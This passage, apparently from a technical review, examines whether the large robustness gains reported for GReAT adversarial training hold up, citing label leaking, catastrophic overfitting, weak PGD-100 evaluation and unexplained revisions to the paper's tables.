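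The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, reports that the best agent on research code broke 21% of the research defences. In the later conference version, a group of agents together broke 37%, and Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30%. The group broke 87% of the defences in the teaching exercises. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The 2025 results contradict this for over a third of the research defences, and newer models are likely to do better.

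A successful automated attack lowers the upper bound on the robust accuracy of the implementation it attacked. Carlini and colleagues caution that this doesn't settle whether the method is robust, because some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned. A failed attack is even harder to interpret. In the March 2025 tests, the agent that did best on research code ran only 31 of the 51 defences in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

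## Do the largest reported gains hold up?

Bayram and Barner report much larger gains for GReAT than other researchers have measured for links between different images. They trained ResNet-18s and attacked them with FGSM and with 100 steps of PGD (PGD-100), changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table shows GReAT beside three of the seven methods in their comparison. Of the seven, topology aligning adversarial training, by Kuang and colleagues, performed best under PGD-100 on both datasets.

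| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM | CIFAR-10 PGD-100 | SVHN clean | SVHN FGSM | SVHN PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.97% | 57.77% | 51.35% | 90.50% | 65.08% | 52.87% |
| TRADES | 83.74% | 59.54% | 52.73% | 90.38% | 73.31% | 57.94% |
| Topology aligning | 83.12% | 59.91% | 54.45% | 90.44% | 72.59% | 59.91% |
| GReAT with SGD | 82.64% | 62.78% | 60.58% | 90.24% | 74.47% | 63.45% |
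| GReAT with Adam | 82.89% | 72.47% | 71.31% | 90.54% | 75.81% | 65.66% |

With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updating the network's weights, GReAT's PGD-100 accuracy was 6.13 points higher than the best rival's on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 points higher on SVHN. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the gains were 16.86 and 5.75 points. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of that rival's.

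On CIFAR-10, switching from SGD to Adam added 10.73 points to GReAT's result, more than its lead over the best competing method when both used SGD. The SGD result is the fairer comparison because Bayram and Barner trained the other methods with SGD only, so the Adam result mixes the effect of the graph with that of the optimiser.

### Higher accuracy under attack than without it

Bayram and Barner also ran ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. These used FGSM, with a limit of 0.2 for the L-infinity attack, which is more than six times 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. One of the datasets contains 3,670 photographs of flowers in five classes. The table gives the results when 80% of the images were used for training.

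| Training | Flowers clean | Flowers FGSM | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7% | 0.5% | 70.1% | 0.4% |
| Graph of clean images | 61.3% | 0.5% | 71.3% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training | 58.3% | 81.9% | 68.8% | 57.0% |
| GReAT, perturbed copies and their neighbours only | 27.7% | 96.8% | 32.7% | 69.4% |
| GReAT | 67.1% | 93.1% | 73.1% | 64.8% |

The graph of clean images gave no protection on flowers and very little on CIFAR-10, as one would expect from the argument about narrow spikes. The other flowers results are much stranger, because three networks were more accurate under attack than on clean photographs.

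Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. GReAT's accuracy on perturbed flowers is 26 points above its clean accuracy, so it must have misclassified at least 26% of the photographs when clean and classified them correctly after the attack. For the version trained only on perturbed copies and their neighbours, this share is at least 69.1%. Whatever the cause, FGSM did not find the worst permitted perturbations.

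The graph can't be the only cause, since ordinary adversarial training also scored higher under attack (81.9%) than on clean images (58.3%). The same thing happened on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images, where adversarial training reached 41.5% under attack and 29.6% on clean images, and GReAT reached 58.3% and 56.0%.

A fairer score would count an image as correct only if the network classifies both its clean and perturbed versions correctly. Bayram and Barner don't report this score, but their tables limit its possible values. If c is clean accuracy and r is accuracy under attack, the share correct both times is at least c + r − 1 and at most the smaller of c and r. On flowers this gives:

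- 60.2% to 67.1% for GReAT
- 40.2% to 58.3% for adversarial training
- 24.5% to 27.7% for the version trained only on perturbed copies and their neighbours

After the correction, GReAT stays ahead of adversarial training, but the version that had the highest accuracy under attack drops to last of the three. The correction can't show how any of them would do against a stronger attack. The test set also has only about 367 photographs, so GReAT's 5.8-point lead in clean accuracy over the clean-image graph amounts to about 21 photographs.

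Bayram and Barner also varied the size of the test perturbations and found that accuracy peaked near the size used in training. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the limit on perturbation size grows, because a larger limit still permits every smaller perturbation. But FGSM produces only one perturbation per image, at full size. A network trained at one size can therefore do worse against a weaker FGSM attack if the resulting images are less like those it was trained on.

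### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same pattern of higher accuracy on perturbed images than on clean ones on ImageNet. Their Inception v3 network, trained on FGSM images and tested with FGSM, correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images perturbed by up to 8/255. They called the effect label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation and so puts information about that label into the image.

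The toy classifier from the first section, with the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄, shows how this can happen. FGSM changes the pixels of every cat image in the directions (−, +, −, +) and those of every dog image in (+, −, +, −). Another network could learn to recognise these two patterns and classify the images from them alone.

Such a pattern would be easy to detect in a larger image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If a network sums them using the signs of a fixed FGSM pattern of size 0.2, the pattern contributes 0.2 × 3,072 ≈ 614 to the total. The centred pixel values typically contribute only about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14, if they are independent of one another and of the pattern. With a deep network, the pattern varies between images and is harder to detect, but Kurakin and colleagues believe one-step perturbations are still simple and predictable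 enough to learn.

Their control experiment supports this explanation. They trained and tested with a one-step attack towards the class predicted to be least likely, so the attack didn't use the correct label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones. They therefore advise against testing with FGSM based on the correct label and suggest using the network's predicted label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without correct labels, because training had changed the loss surface so that the one-step direction sometimes lowered the loss.

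Label leaking is a plausible explanation for the flowers results. The version trained only on perturbed copies and their neighbours reached 96.8% under attack, while no network exceeded 67.1% on clean photographs. An attack that ignored the correct label would compute each perturbed photograph from only the clean one and the network, so it could not add information about which flower the photograph shows. It might make the existing information easier to use, but the label is a more likely source of such a large improvement. Repeating the test with an attack that uses predicted labels would help settle the question.

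The source of the test images could have made leaking worse. Bayram and Barner write that they tested each model on "the same clean and adversarially perturbed test data". This may mean that they made one set of perturbed images by attacking the ordinary network and tested every network on it, so the other networks faced only transferred perturbations. GReAT's algorithm also makes its training copies by attacking an ordinarily trained network, so the training and test images could then contain very similar patterns. But the quoted phrase might only mean that all the tests started from the same photographs.

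### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also fail in a way that FGSM tests don't reveal. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
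| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The collapse to 0% is called catastrophic overfitting, and it happens within a couple of passes through the training data. In an example from *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it came around the 13th pass. Accuracy against 10-step PGD dropped sharply on the test images, while accuracy against FGSM rose on both training and test images, so an evaluation using only FGSM would have shown an improvement.

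Wong and colleagues trace the collapse to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. Starting from the clean image, FGSM changes each pixel value by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network is never trained on the values in between. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 on a clean image, trails by 1 after half the FGSM perturbation and leads by 1 after all of it. FGSM applies only the full perturbation, so it misses the error halfway, but PGD can find it. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations did tend to lie further inside the permitted range than those for a robust network.

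*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes the failure as gradient masking, in which the network learns to make its gradient useless to FGSM. A random start often prevents this. Later methods vary the starting point in other ways or keep the gradients at clean and perturbed images similar. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that these methods still don't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still uses FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the failure.

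The collapse is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single mini-batch after each pass through the data and stopped training if accuracy suddenly fell. Bayram and Barner report no PGD results for the flowers networks, so catastrophic overfitting could have gone unnoticed there. It could also have occurred together with label leaking, and FGSM accuracy alone can't distinguish between them.

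### The evidence from PGD-100

Neither label leaking nor catastrophic overfitting readily explains GReAT's main results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared under attacks with many steps, presumably because these attacks produce more varied and less predictable perturbations. Catastrophic overfitting would have left accuracy near zero under PGD, provided the attack used the trained network's own gradients. GReAT trained with SGD was still 60.58% accurate, and GReAT outperformed every method it was compared with on both datasets. These results are the best evidence that its gains are at least partly real.

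But PGD-100 can still miss damaging perturbations, as Auto-PGD with the usual loss did on one of the networks that Croce and Hein tested. Bayram and Barner don't report a step size or any restarts for PGD-100, and they didn't run AutoAttack or an attack designed for GReAT. Researchers now report AutoAttack results alongside those for FGSM and PGD-100, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

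On CIFAR-10, the small gap between GReAT's FGSM and PGD-100 results is a reason for caution. Going from one attack step to 100 lowered accuracy by 6.42 points for adversarial training and 6.81 for TRADES, but by only 2.20 for GReAT with SGD and 1.16 with Adam. The loss may be almost linear around each image, in which case one step is nearly the best attack and the robustness may be real. Or the gradients may be misleading, so that the extra steps make little progress. On SVHN, GReAT lost 11.02 and 10.15 points, closer to the 12.21 points for adversarial training, so this concern applies mainly to CIFAR-10.

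The PGD-100 attack might also not have targeted the complete trained classifier. Ambiguous sentences in Bayram and Barner's paper leave open the possibility that they reused images perturbed for another network, or attacked a classifier without the DenseNet121 that supplied its inputs. Either would make the reported accuracy too high. The rival methods appear to have been attacked directly, since TRADES scored 52.73%, close to the 50.64% that Zhang and colleagues measured on a ResNet-18 with PGD-20. Reused images could therefore explain GReAT's lead only if GReAT was tested differently from its rivals, and nothing in the paper establishes that it was.

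### Comparison with AutoAttack results

If the 71.31% for GReAT with Adam were AutoAttack accuracy, it would rank fourth on RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The three entries above it use far larger networks and 300 million synthetic images. The best ResNet-18 trained without extra images has 52.48%, almost 19 points below GReAT. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still lists the leaderboard's best result, 73.71%, in first place.

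*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomised classifier. That figure comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, which averages gradients over repeated runs, so it should not be ranked with the other results.

GReAT's result also looks unusual relative to its clean accuracy. The ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy is 86.0% for GReAT with Adam and 73.3% with SGD. It is 61.9% for adversarial training in the same comparison and 78.7% for the best RobustBench network under AutoAttack. GReAT with Adam would therefore lose a smaller share of its correct answers under attack than the best network on the leaderboard.

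These comparisons favour GReAT, because PGD-100 is a weaker test than AutoAttack. The TRADES and PGD-trained networks that Croce and Hein retested lost about 3 points compared with their original figures. If GReAT lost the same amount, it would score about 68% with Adam and 57% with SGD. Even the lower figure would be close to the 58.50% that RobustBench lists for a similar network trained with 100 million synthetic images. But networks with masked gradients can lose far more, so these estimates may be too high. Most of the gains from ATFS were also smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD.

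GReAT's results are surprising but not impossible. Its graph uses features that DenseNet121 learned from ImageNet, and this outside information might help. But other methods that used a second network to guide training, such as TRAIN and LBGAT, gained at most a few points of AutoAttack accuracy in most comparisons.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the training copies came from FGSM or PGD, which affects how to interpret the PGD-100 results. FGSM training from the clean image would risk catastrophic overfitting, at least if Bayram and Barner regenerated the copies during training. Even without a sudden collapse, one-step training can give almost no protection. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step perturbations kept only 3.0% accuracy at 8/255 under a many-step attack towards the least likely class, compared with 1.8% for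 an ordinary network. The ResNet-18 results are easier to believe if Bayram and Barner made the copies with PGD and regenerated them as the network changed, but their printed algorithm generates the copies only once.

They also selected the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Random variation between checkpoints might add about a point, far too little to explain a gain of 6 or 17 points. The choice of attack could matter more. If masked gradients weaken PGD in some epochs, selecting the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy favours those epochs, as the unstable TRADES runs showed.

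The CIFAR-10 ablation figures changed between the 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper. All 12 accuracies under attack for GReAT and the variant trained without clean images fell by 1 to 10 percentage points. With 80% of the data, for example, GReAT's accuracy under the L-infinity attack fell from 66.8% to 64.8%. The clean accuracies and all the baselines stayed the same, and every change was a whole number of points, although the tables report tenths. Retraining or repeating the attack would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Bayram and Barner don't explain the changes where they present the results. The flowers results are identical in both versions, although the description of the network changed from four convolutional layers to six.

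The 2024 abstract reports a gain of 10.57% on SVHN under FGSM, which doesn't match the results table. Under FGSM, GReAT with Adam is 2.50 percentage points more accurate than TRADES, the best rival, and 10.73 points more accurate than adversarial training. The relative increases are 3.4% and 16.5%. The closest match is the 10.58-point gain of GReAT with SGD over adversarial training under PGD-100, so the abstract may name the wrong attack. That error would not affect the accuracies in the table.

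There appears to be no independent replication of GReAT and no released network, and RobustBench does not list the method. Running AutoAttack would therefore require training a new network with guessed values for the similarity threshold and the strength of the graph penalty. If the new network did poorly, the original may not have been robust either, or the guesses may simply have been wrong.
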